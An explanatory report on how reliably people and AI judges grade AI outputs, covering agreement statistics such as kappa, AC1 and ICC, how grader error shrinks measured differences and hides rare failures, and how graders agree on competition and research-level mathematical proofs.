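# How reliably people can grade AI outputs, by type of task

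## Grading, agreement and oversight: the terms explained

In human grading of AI outputs, a person reads an answer, a proof or a piece of code and marks it right or wrong, scores it, or says which of two outputs is better. AI models can also grade, but in this report "grader" means a person unless the sentence names a model. Two qualified graders often disagree about the same output, and how often depends heavily on the kind of work and the question they are asked. The problem predates AI, and radiologists have known since the 1940s that different readers, and even the same reader on different occasions, see different things in one image, as Geijer, Båth and Wessman recount in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025).

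### Why human grades matter

Human grades shape models during training. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the dominant technique for fitting a language model to human goals. People rank several possible outputs of a model. Developers use the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that can score any output, and then adjust the language model to produce outputs with higher scores. The reward model now does the scoring, so training can reward mistakes that graders made consistently. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train directly on the graders' preferences without a reward model, so they depend on the graders just as much.

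People also score benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which researchers compare AI systems. A computer can score the work if there is an answer key, meaning a reference answer, test suite or formal checker that settles correctness without anyone's opinion. Much work has no such key. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge, an AI agent that opens the files in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The center calibrated it on earlier models but concluded that human judges are still necessary. A judge has to catch problems like those in a bathroom design by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which delivered an attractive picture made by an image generator, while the 3D model the picture should have been based on was untextured and misshapen.

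Evaluators check an automated judge, meaning a model that grades outputs, against human grades. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which evaluators collect several human ratings for each item, merge them into a single "gold" rating, and measure how often the automated judge matches it. If most of the human raters make the same mistake, a judge scores higher on this test by repeating the mistake than by avoiding it.

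### Scalable oversight

All of this assumes that the grader can tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight is the research field that deals with cases where people can't do this unaided. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both this definition and an older one from Amodei and colleagues (2016), the problem of making good use of a limited amount of human oversight in training. Proposed methods include giving the overseer more computing power, or having two capable systems argue against each other in front of a judge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as an open problem how to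 keep oversight reliable when the humans involved make systematic errors. It also notes that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, although *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. To test such methods today, Bowman and colleagues proposed experiments based on sandwiching, in which non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do. Experts then check whether they succeeded, so the results can be no more reliable than the experts' grades.

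### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated or independent gradings of the same outputs give the same result. Validity is how far a grade measures what it is meant to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which makes it perfectly reliable but wrong. A thermometer whose readings vary at random is no use either, so a grade has to be reasonably reliable to be valid, but reliability doesn't guarantee validity.

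Graders can be consistent and still be wrong. Suppose an AI system writes that people use only ten percent of their brains, which is false. Three graders have all heard the claim since school, so they mark it correct. They agree completely, and they would give the same mark again next week.

Their mistake is a systematic error, one that graders share. Averaging many grades reduces random errors, which differ from grader to grader, but it doesn't remove systematic errors, and measures of agreement don't reveal them. Changing the procedure sometimes does reveal them. For example, judges who compare two answers may favor whichever comes first. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter recommends showing the pair again in the opposite order, because a judge with that habit will then contradict its own verdict. More often, the only remedy is to compare the grades with an outside standard. Geijer and colleagues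 point out that there is often no such standard for the quality of medical images, so researchers study reliability and leave validity largely unassessed. The same is true of much AI output.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. In this invented example, graders A and B each judge the same 100 outputs:

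| | B: acceptable | B: not acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: acceptable** | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| **A: not acceptable** | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 35 = 80 outputs, or 80 percent. With only two verdicts to choose from, though, even people who guess will often coincide. Cohen's kappa tries to take this into account:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

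Cohen estimated chance agreement as how often the two graders would agree if each kept their own approval rate but gave verdicts at random. A approves 60 percent of the outputs and B approves 50 percent, so by chance they would both approve 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 of the outputs and both reject 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20, for a chance agreement of 0.50. Since their actual agreement is 0.80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

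Papers often describe kappa values in words using a scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* mentions that Landis and Koch acknowledged the boundaries were arbitrary.

The correction for chance is open to dispute because nobody observes which agreements were lucky. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter from the statistician Gwet's handbook, objects that multiplying the two graders' approval rates, as Cohen does, gives a probability of agreement only if their verdicts are independent, and they aren't when both graders are responding to the same work. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) more neutrally describes "chance" as a baseline that follows from a particular model of how people would have graded otherwise.

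### When almost every output is acceptable

The choice of baseline matters most when one verdict dominates. Suppose the AI system improves, and the same two people grade 100 new outputs:

| | B: acceptable | B: not acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: acceptable** | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| **A: not acceptable** | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Agreement has risen to 90 percent, but chance agreement is now 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox.

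Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but calculates chance agreement differently. With two possible verdicts, chance agreement is 2 × q × (1 − q), where q is the average of the two approval rates. When q is 0.95, this is only 0.095, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.89. For the earlier batch, AC1 is 0.60, the same as kappa to two decimals. So the two coefficients differ widely only when the verdicts are lopsided.

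The near-zero kappa reflects a real pattern in the table above, where the two graders rejected ten outputs between them but never the same one. That should worry anyone who wants graders to catch bad outputs. A high AC1 doesn't rule out this concern. Two graders who each approved 95 percent of outputs at random, without opening them, would agree about 90 percent of the time, with an AC1 of about 0.9 and an expected kappa of zero. However, two careful graders who each made five mistakes on a batch with no bad outputs could produce the same table. The batch contains too few rejections to tell these cases apart, whichever coefficient is used.

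Published data show the same ambiguity. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, by Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. They agreed in 84 percent of cases on whether a trial had randomized individuals or communities, yet kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. The low kappa looks misleading because nearly every trial had in fact randomized individuals, and Zec and colleagues recommend AC1 as a general rule. Their results for the trials' design support that advice less well. Kappa was 0.23 and AC1 was 0.78, but by the paper's own account the evaluators lacked the expertise to tell the rarer designs from the common "parallel" one, so the low kappa was more useful as a warning.

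Papers on AI also report low kappas despite high agreement. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which gathers reports of AI harms from social media comments, had two annotators check its automated steps. They judged most items correct, but kappa fell as low as 0.000 where one of them gave every item the same verdict. Kappa has to be zero in those cases, because observed agreement equals chance agreement however well the other annotator grades. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters agreed on all 14 models for one attribute, yet the paper lists a kappa of 0.00. When both raters give every item the same score, the formula divides zero by zero, so the 0.00 is a convention rather than a measurement. A study of reviews of papers in Nature-family journals also found high agreement with a low kappa.

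AC1 is therefore best treated as a different measure from kappa. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites a warning from the statisticians Vach and Gerke that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the quantity under study. Geijer and colleagues add that the Landis and Koch labels do not apply to AC1, and they suggest reporting at least two indicators. Reporting the full table of counts is better still when there is room.

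### Measures for scores and for many graders

Weighted kappa suits ordered scales because it treats grades of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than grades of 4 and 5. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of graders and any type of scale, even when some grades are missing.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from a given source, usually real differences between the items. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) writes it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. If one grader always marks two points lower than another, the "consistency" version of the ICC ignores that gap, while the "absolute agreement" version counts it as disagreement.

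### Why figures from different studies cannot simply be ranked

The base rate, meaning the share of outputs that are acceptable, can change an agreement coefficient even when the graders' accuracy stays the same. Suppose two graders each judge 90 percent of outputs correctly, whether the outputs are good or bad, and make their errors independently. On a batch that is half good, they agree 82 percent of the time and kappa is 0.64, which is "substantial" agreement on the Landis and Koch scale. On a batch that is 95 percent good, they still agree 82 percent of the time, but kappa drops to 0.25, which is only "fair", while AC1 rises from 0.64 to 0.76.

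Kappa depends on how many categories graders can choose from and whether near misses earn partial credit. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, raters judged how easy models were to obtain and run, and whenever they disagreed, their ratings were one level apart. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit, was 0.912, and unweighted kappa was lower. An ICC can describe one grader or the average of several, and Geijer and colleagues consider it impossible to understand if the paper omits such settings.

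Agreement also depends on who the graders are and which items they grade. Agreement among specialists is poor evidence of how much typical graders would agree. Less expert graders do not always agree less, because they may share a default answer, as the evaluators of trial designs apparently did. The choice of items has a particularly strong effect on the ICC. If grading errors have a variance of 4 and the quality of the essays has a variance of 16, the ICC is 16/(16 + 4), or 0.8. If removing the obviously good and obviously bad essays reduces the variance in quality to 4, the ICC falls to 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5, even though the same graders make the same errors.

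Geijer and colleagues conclude that kappa values from different studies can be compared only in broad terms. Comparisons within one study, where the same graders apply the same scale to different kinds of work, are better justified, though the base rates may still differ.

### Four sources of disagreement

An agreement coefficient measures how much graders disagree but not why, and how to resolve a disagreement depends on its cause. Sometimes one grader has missed an error. Suppose two people check a household budget that an AI system drew up, and only one of them adds up the column again and finds that the total is $40 too low. They will agree once the other person sees the correct sum.

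Disagreements are harder to settle when graders apply different standards. For example, two teachers may notice the same three spelling mistakes in an AI-written cover letter, but one passes it because the content is sound and the other fails it. A rubric, a written list of criteria, can reduce this disagreement if it specifies how much spelling counts.

Missing information produces disagreements that graders cannot resolve by reading more closely. For example, suppose an AI system suggests a bottle of whisky as a present for a colleague. One grader assumes the colleague drinks, the other fears that the colleague does not, and nothing in the request shows who is right.

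Finally, graders may disagree because they hold different values. For example, a user asks whether to tell a friend that her husband is having an affair, and the AI system advises telling her. A grader who puts honesty first approves of the advice, while one who believes that outsiders should stay out of a marriage does not. Both have read the answer carefully, know the same facts and have made no mistake, so further checking won't make them agree.

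These causes are easier to separate in examples than in data. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish missing context and vague criteria from plain rater error, and note that one person may find two ratings reasonable. If the form allows only one answer, two graders can appear to disagree when both find either rating reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and 8 commercial models, automated judges chosen using single-answer ratings performed up to 30 percent worse than those chosen when raters could mark every answer they found reasonable. On a task about toxic comments, Mistral Small was the best judge by the multiple-answer ratings and second worst by the single-answer ones.

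People who seem to disagree about values may also just have no opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of behavioral research in which people answered questions without holding a view, or formed one on the spot from cues in the question. In the paper's analysis of two RLHF datasets, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. The inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, so collecting more answers of the same kind would not have averaged it out.

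## How grader error limits what a score can show

If two people disagree about whether a proof is correct, one of them is wrong. So for questions with a true answer, an evaluator can use disagreement between graders to estimate how often they make mistakes, and then use that error rate to judge how far to trust a score, a comparison or a claim about rare failures.

### From agreement to an error rate

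Suppose two graders answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong with probability p, independently of the other. They agree when both are right, which has probability (1 − p)², and when both are wrong, which has probability p²:

agreement = (1 − p)² + p²

Solving for the error rate p gives 1 − 2p = √(2 × agreement − 1). Expert graders in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, agreed 71 percent of the time. If the formula applied to them, 1 − 2p would be √0.42, or 0.648, and p would be about 18 percent. Agreement of 90 percent would imply an error rate of about 5 percent. Grader error has also been estimated for the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of human-graded proofs written by AI.

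The formula assumes that every output has a true answer, that both graders err equally often, and that they err as often on good outputs as on bad ones. It also assumes independence, meaning that an output which misleads one grader is no more likely than any other to mislead the second. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because some outputs are harder to judge than others. Counting mistakes shows how much depends on it. Every disagreement contains one mistake and every joint mistake contains two, so:

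average error rate = ½ × disagreement rate + share of outputs that both graders get wrong

When two graders mark outputs as right or wrong, their average error rate is half the rate at which they disagree plus the rate at which both are wrong. If they agree on 71 percent of outputs, the first term is 14.5 percent. If they also have equal error rates and err independently, the second is about 3 percent, for a total of about 18 percent. But suppose the graders never err on the 42 percent of outputs that are easy and guess at random on the other 58 percent. They still agree 71 percent of the time, yet each is wrong on 29 percent of the outputs. The disagreement rate therefore sets a minimum for the average error rate, but even high agreement doesn't set a useful maximum.

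If no true answer exists, p has no meaning. If each grader in the example were instead equally likely to hold either of two defensible opinions on the 58 percent, agreement would again be 71 percent, but nobody would have made a mistake.

Agreement figures alone can't distinguish these situations. Guerdan and colleagues prove that when a form allows only one answer, the answers show which ratings people found reasonable only if the task tells raters what to do when several ratings fit, for instance by offering a "maybe" option. Without that instruction, collecting more answers doesn't help.

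### Differences between systems shrink

Let q be the share of a system's outputs that are right. A grader with error rate p approves right outputs with probability 1 − p and wrong ones with probability p:

approval rate = q × (1 − p) + (1 − q) × p = p + (1 − 2p) × q

When an evaluator subtracts one system's approval rate from another's, the p at the front cancels:

observed gap = (1 − 2p) × true gap

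If a grader misjudges 18 percent of both correct and incorrect outputs (p = 18 percent), the gap between two systems' approval rates is 0.64 times the true gap in their accuracy. A system that is right 95 percent of the time gets an approval rate of 78.8 percent, and one that is right 99 percent of the time gets 81.4 percent, so the true gap of 4 points looks like 2.6. The first system makes five times as many mistakes, but the grader rejects 21 percent of its outputs and 19 percent of the other's. A perfect system would get an approval rate of 82 percent.

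The smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance. The expected gap is twice its standard error with about 145 outputs from each system if grading is flawless, but reaching that ratio with this grader takes about 1,950 from each.

*Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, derives the general factor for a classifier whose false-positive and false-negative rates differ. The factor is sensitivity + specificity − 1, where sensitivity is the probability of recognizing a true case and specificity is the probability of recognizing a false one. When both equal 1 − p, the factor is 1 − 2p.

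The derivation assumes that graders have the same error rates on both systems. That is a strong assumption for AI outputs, since one system may write in a style that graders find easier to follow. Suppose graders err on 10 percent of the outputs of the 95 percent system and on 18 percent of the outputs of the 99 percent system. The approval rates are then 86.0 and 81.4 percent, so the worse system leads by almost five points. Grading more outputs would shrink the margin of error but would not correct the ranking.

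If the error rates are known, an evaluator can reverse the shrinkage with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI judges:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first system above, the correction gives (0.788 + 0.82 − 1) / 0.64 = 0.95. This restores the size of the gap but not the lost precision, because dividing by 0.64 also enlarges the sampling error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small. The error rates have to come from a calibration set, a batch of outputs whose true quality someone has established. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) combines the correction with confidence intervals.

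A wrong estimate of p distorts individual scores more than the difference between them. If the evaluator believes p is 15 percent when it is really 18, the corrected scores are 91 and 95 percent instead of 95 and 99. Both are about four points too low, but the gap between them shrinks only from 4 points to 3.7.

### Scores on a scale

For marks out of 100, what matters is how far off a grader is. Classical test theory, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, treats each score as a true score plus an unrelated error. Reliability, like the intraclass correlation, is then a share of variance, the part that comes from true scores. Spearman's attenuation formula gives the correlation an evaluator can expect to see between two imperfect measures:

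observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Revelle and Condon (2014), in a handbook chapter also called *Reliability*, derive the formula and describe how Spearman used it in 1904 to correct a correlation for unreliable ratings. Ratings of "mental character" in pairs of brothers correlated at 0.52, about the same as the brothers' physical traits. After the correction, the correlation was 0.81.

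Averaging several graders raises reliability. If each grader has reliability r, the Spearman-Brown formula for the average of k graders is:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Say that one essay grader has a reliability of 0.5. For four graders, the formula gives 4 × 0.5 / (1 + 3 × 0.5), or 0.8. Now take an automated scorer that always gives the same essay the same mark, and whose marks correlate at 0.9 with the true scores. Its apparent quality depends on how many people it is compared with:

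| Human graders averaged | Reliability | Correlation for the 0.9 scorer | Correlation for a flawless scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

The last column is the square root of the reliability, the highest correlation that any scorer can be expected to reach with those grades.

Unreliable scores also exaggerate extremes. The best estimate of an output's true score is the batch average plus the reliability times the score's distance from that average. If the batch averages 60 and one grader with a reliability of 0.5 gives an essay 80, the expected true score is 70. If 80 is the average of four such graders' marks, the reliability rises to 0.8 and the expected true score to 76. Anyone who keeps only the top-scoring outputs is partly selecting lucky grades, and training a model on grades can likewise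 reward grader error.

When the aim is to rank AI systems, the choice of tasks adds error of its own. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter divides the error in a system's average score into three parts, for a design in which every grader marks every task:

error variance = A / tasks + B / graders + C / (tasks × graders)

A is the error variance from systems that happen to suit particular tasks, B is from graders who favor particular systems, and C is from everything else. Suppose the true differences between systems have a variance of 4, and A, B and C are 20, 1 and 40. If one grader marks 1,000 tasks, the error variance is 0.02 + 1 + 0.04 = 1.06, and the reliability is 4 / (4 + 1.06), or 0.79. If four graders each mark the same 100 tasks, the error variance is 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.55, and the reliability is 0.88. The second design is more reliable with 400 grades than the first is with 1,000, because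 adding tasks does not reduce the error from a single grader's preference for particular systems.

These formulas deal only with random error. The theory's "true score" is the average over endless repetitions, and Revelle and Condon caution that it includes any systematic bias. Suppose the variance in each grader's essay marks is 10, of which 4 comes from quality, 1 from a shared preference for long essays and 5 from individual error. If length is unrelated to quality, two graders' marks correlate at (4 + 1) / 10 = 0.5, and the Spearman-Brown formula again gives a reliability of 0.8 for four graders. But only 4 / (4 + 1 + 1.25), or 64 percent, of the variance in their average comes from quality. As more graders are added, the reliability approaches 1, but the share due to quality never exceeds 80 percent.

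### When failures are rare

Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad, and a grader is right 95 percent of the time on good and bad outputs alike. The expected results for 100,000 outputs are:

| | Flagged as bad | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bad** | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| **Good** | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| **Total** | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

This grader would flag about 51 of every 1,000 outputs, and about 50 of those flags would be false. Someone who passed every output without reading it would be more accurate, at 99.9 percent, but would miss every bad output.

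The grader flags 5.09 percent of the outputs. It would have flagged 5.00 percent if none were bad, and 5.45 percent if there were five times as many bad outputs. An evaluator therefore can't conclude from the raw flag rate that 5 percent of outputs are bad, or that almost none are. An evaluator would need about 235,000 outputs to detect the difference between 5.00 and 5.09 percent, and would also have to know the false-alarm rate to within less than a tenth of a percentage point.

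The Rogan-Gladen correction matters most at low rates, where false positives make up a larger share of detections. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1 percent and a specificity of 96.8 percent. With those values, the correction leaves an observed rate of 20 percent almost unchanged but lowers an observed 5 percent to about 2 percent. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when the true rate is 0.1 percent, even a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent makes about half of all detections false.

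Rechecking the flagged outputs helps a great deal if the second check is independent. Another grader with 95 percent accuracy who looks only at the 5,090 flagged outputs would flag about 90 bad ones and 250 good ones again. A third independent check would leave about 86 bad and 12 good, but the three checks together would miss 14 of the 100 bad outputs. A second grader who makes the same mistakes as the first would remove none of the false alarms.

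*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports a case from educational software in which AI judges look for failures. At first, only 24 of the judges' 4,002 flags (0.6 percent) pointed to genuine failures. After the developers recalibrated the judges, 43 of 88 flags (49 percent) did.

Even when a grader's alarms are more accurate, evaluators still need to know what it missed. In the table above, only about one in 19,000 of the outputs that passed is bad, so few evaluators could review enough random samples to find them. They can plant known failures instead, but a small set gives weak evidence. If a grader catches all 12 planted failures, the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate still extends down to 73.5 percent. Planted failures may also be easier to spot than natural ones.

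Missed failures can make a system look much safer than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that monitored agents handling transactions and recognized only about a fifth of the known types of defect. In one test the judge flagged nothing, and the formula for estimating the true defect rate from the share of outputs flagged doesn't work when that share is zero. The paper gives a rough estimate that if such a judge flags 10 percent of outputs, about half of all outputs may be defective.

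Even a perfect grader needs a large sample to rule out rare failures. If an evaluator finds no failures in n independent outputs, they can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 outputs. A system with that failure rate would pass all 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, 73 percent of the time. If the grader catches only one failure in five, the required sample rises to about 15,000.

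### Panels and majority votes

A panel of three is wrong when two of its members are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or when all three are:

majority error = 3p² × (1 − p) + p³

If three graders each make independent errors 18 percent of the time, their majority vote is wrong 8.6 percent of the time, less than half as often as a single grader. The Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, generalizes this result to show that a majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, provided that voters are independent and each is right more often than not.

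The error rate can't fall below the rate of mistakes that all graders share. Suppose 10 percent of outputs contain a plausible falsehood that every grader believes, such as the claim that people use only ten percent of their brains. If the graders err independently on 8.9 percent of the remaining outputs, each grader's overall error rate is still 18 percent.

| Graders | Majority error, independent mistakes | Majority error, some mistakes shared |
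|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 10.6% |
| 9 | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| No limit | 0% | 10.0% |

The graders who share mistakes also appear more accurate than the independent graders, although individually they are not. Any two of them agree on 85 percent of outputs, compared with 70 percent for two independent graders. An evaluator who put 85 percent into the agreement formula would get an error rate of about 8 percent, less than half the true rate.

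A majority vote can be wrong more often than a single grader. On outputs so misleading that each grader is wrong 70 percent of the time, a majority of three independent graders is wrong 78 percent of the time.

Panels of AI judges have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine models' judgments with a known answer key and found that together they carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it would have been if their errors had been independent, and weighting the votes differently couldn't make up the loss. Adding one grader who makes different mistakes helps more than adding several who make the same ones.

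### In what sense agreement is a ceiling

A machine can score higher than the rate at which two people agree, though many papers treat that rate as the maximum. Two independent graders who each err on 18 percent of outputs agree on about 70 percent of them. A machine that never erred would agree with either grader on 82 percent of outputs, and with the majority of three such graders on 91 percent. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) reports a large set of simulations in which models beat the agreement between annotators, especially when the annotators were noisy.

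An automated grader can exceed the rate at which people agree with each other without being better than they are. If it has the same 18 percent error rate as a person, it agrees with any one person 70 percent of the time, just as another person would. But it agrees with the majority of a three-person panel 77 percent of the time, because the majority is wrong less often than its individual members. Saying that the machine "exceeds human agreement" would be true but misleading. The fair comparison is with how often one more person would agree with the same panel.

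*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimates an upper bound for models from how well single raters match the aggregated ratings. It notes that a model may exceed this bound because it is only an estimate. A model may also exceed it because a single rater's answers contain that person's random errors, and the model may have fewer.

If a panel of graders is wrong 8.6 percent of the time, a perfect system scores about 91 percent against its grades, and a score above that is no longer evidence of a better system. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a more extreme case. When labels are only 60 percent certain, anyone's expected score is about 60 percent, so the test can't separate experts from non-experts. In the paper's experiments, models outscored people on uncertain items even though the models were much weaker on items with clear answers.

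Human grades can still sometimes prove that a system is more accurate than the graders. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) shows that a system's true accuracy is at least as high as its rate of agreement with the panel, provided that where the panel is wrong, the system is more likely to be right than to give any particular wrong answer. For yes-or-no questions, this means the system must be right on more than half of the questions the panel gets wrong. A system that has learned from similar graders may well fail this condition, and no one can tell from the panel's grades whether it does.

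In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) studied whether image generators draw better pictures after writing a plan. They used an AI judge to score, from 0 to 2, how well each picture matched a description. To check the judge, four annotators scored 168 of the images. Pairs of annotators gave the same score 58 percent of the time, with an average weighted kappa of 0.531, and some annotators were much stricter than others.

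The judge's weighted kappa against the annotators' consensus was 0.729, higher than between any two people. Its kappa against individual annotators was between 0.532 and 0.581, about what another person would have achieved. Xu and colleagues conclude that replacing the judge with a fifth human would not have made the scores more reliable. The sample contained equal numbers of images at each of the judge's score levels, so the exact values apply to that mix, not to the images as a whole.

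A further experiment found an error that did not show up in the agreement figures. Two annotators scored pictures for 40 new prompts, which let the researchers compare methods directly. The judge rated pictures made from a short reference description 0.38 points higher than pictures made from the generator's own plan. The annotators rated them 0.03 points higher, with a standard error of 0.11. An earlier test had found no bias toward particular methods, but it could not have detected a bias smaller than about 0.45 points. The researchers withdrew the claim that the short description was better.

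## Mathematical proofs

A mathematical proof is supposed to show, step by step, that a statement must be true, and one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Graders who disagree about whether a proof is correct can in principle resolve the disagreement by checking the disputed step, which makes proofs one of the more favorable cases for human grading. How often graders disagree before they discuss a proof depends on the mathematics and on the exact question they are answering.

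### Competition proofs

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains human verdicts on 5,062 proofs that six AI models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. About 84 percent of the problems were at high-school level, many from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and the rest were at undergraduate level. The 13 judges had competed at the IMO or reached their country's final selection stage for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect without knowing which model had written it, and they saw an official solution if there was one.

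Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed 90.4 percent of the time. Judges accepted 43 percent of all proofs, so two people accepting proofs at random at that rate would agree about 51 percent of the time. If the double-graded proofs were typical, kappa was about 0.80. Dekoninck and colleagues estimated from the agreement rate that each judge was wrong about 5 percent of the time, assuming that judges err independently.

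A coordinator looked into the disagreements. Some came from ambiguous instructions, which the team then improved, but most arose because one judge had overlooked an error in the proof, which clearer instructions can't fix. These oversights also make it doubtful that the judges' mistakes are independent, since both may miss a well-hidden error. The average error rate must be at least half the disagreement rate, or 4.8 percent, so the estimate of 5 percent allows for very few errors that both judges missed.

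Overlooked errors also bias the grades upward, since a judge who misses an error passes a flawed proof. If all the mistakes were of this kind, judges would have accepted 5 flawed proofs in every 100 they graded. Since they accepted only 43 in every 100, about 12 percent of the accepted proofs would be wrong. For anyone who trains a model on the accepted proofs, the 12 percent matters more than the 5 percent.

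The judges worked under good conditions. They could decline to grade proofs that were too convoluted or outside their expertise, which removed some of the proofs they would have been most likely to disagree on. After the first several hundred proofs, they also received lists of possible problems from OpenAI's o4-mini, without a verdict, and reported that the lists made them faster and more accurate. Dekoninck and colleagues checked whether the lists had biased the judges toward o4-mini's verdicts, and found that the judges agreed with those verdicts about as often as they had before receiving the lists.

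Where a problem has a final answer, marking only that answer is easier and more reliable than judging the proof, but it gives full marks to a model that reaches the right answer by a bad argument. When Dekoninck and colleagues required a correct proof as well as a correct answer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8 percent of its score and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30 percent.

AI models can grade competition proofs about as well as these judges. GPT-5's verdicts matched the human labels 90.8 percent of the time, roughly as often as a second judge's did. If one label in twenty is wrong, even a perfect grader would match only about 95 percent of them. Models may do worse on more advanced material. *QEDBench* (2026) reports that AI judges systematically scored university-level proofs higher than human experts did, by up to 0.18 on average for models such as Claude Opus 4.5.

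### Research mathematics

Agreement is much lower in *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark has 77 problems by research mathematicians, who describe 23 of them as open research questions. Each problem's author grades the answers without knowing which model wrote them, giving 0 for no progress, 1 for minor progress, 2 for major progress and 3 for a full solution. When several judges graded the same answers in a small reliability test, they gave the same score 56.2 percent of the time and were within one point of each other 89.6 percent of the time.

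The second figure is a much weaker result than the agreement rate for competition proofs, although the two numbers are similar. Two people who each picked one of the four scores at random would be within one point of each other 62.5 percent of the time. In about one comparison in ten, the graders were at least two points apart, which is the distance between minor progress and a full solution.

Progress is harder to judge than correctness. If an answer contains the right idea but leaves out the hardest lemma (an intermediate result that the main proof depends on), one mathematician may see most of a solution because the idea took months to find, while another may see very little because all the work is in the lemma. Graders also ticked boxes for types of error and achievement, and agreement on these ranged from 66.7 to 93.7 percent. Schmitt and colleagues attribute this to some of the categories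 being subjective, since mathematicians differ in what they find useful or insightful.

Reliability also depends on the grader's knowledge. One expert admitted that they had not known the correct approach that the models took, although it was "relatively fundamental". A problem's author knows at least one solution very well, but an AI system may return a different one that draws on another part of the literature. Another grader may not know either solution.

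The low agreement limits what we can conclude from the benchmark's main results. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved an estimated 49 percent of the problems completely and Gemini 3.1 Pro 46 percent, but that difference depends on where each author drew the line between major progress and a full solution. Schmitt and colleagues treat the two models as statistically tied. They also gave the models follow-up questions with final answers that a computer could mark. Scores on these questions correlated at 0.51 with the human grades, and unreliable grading would lower that correlation.

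### First Proof: specialists as referees

In the First Proof project, mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but not yet published, so that no AI system can have seen the solutions. Anyone could post an attempt at the first batch, in February 2026, and there was no formal grading. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organizers found some of the posted solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness".

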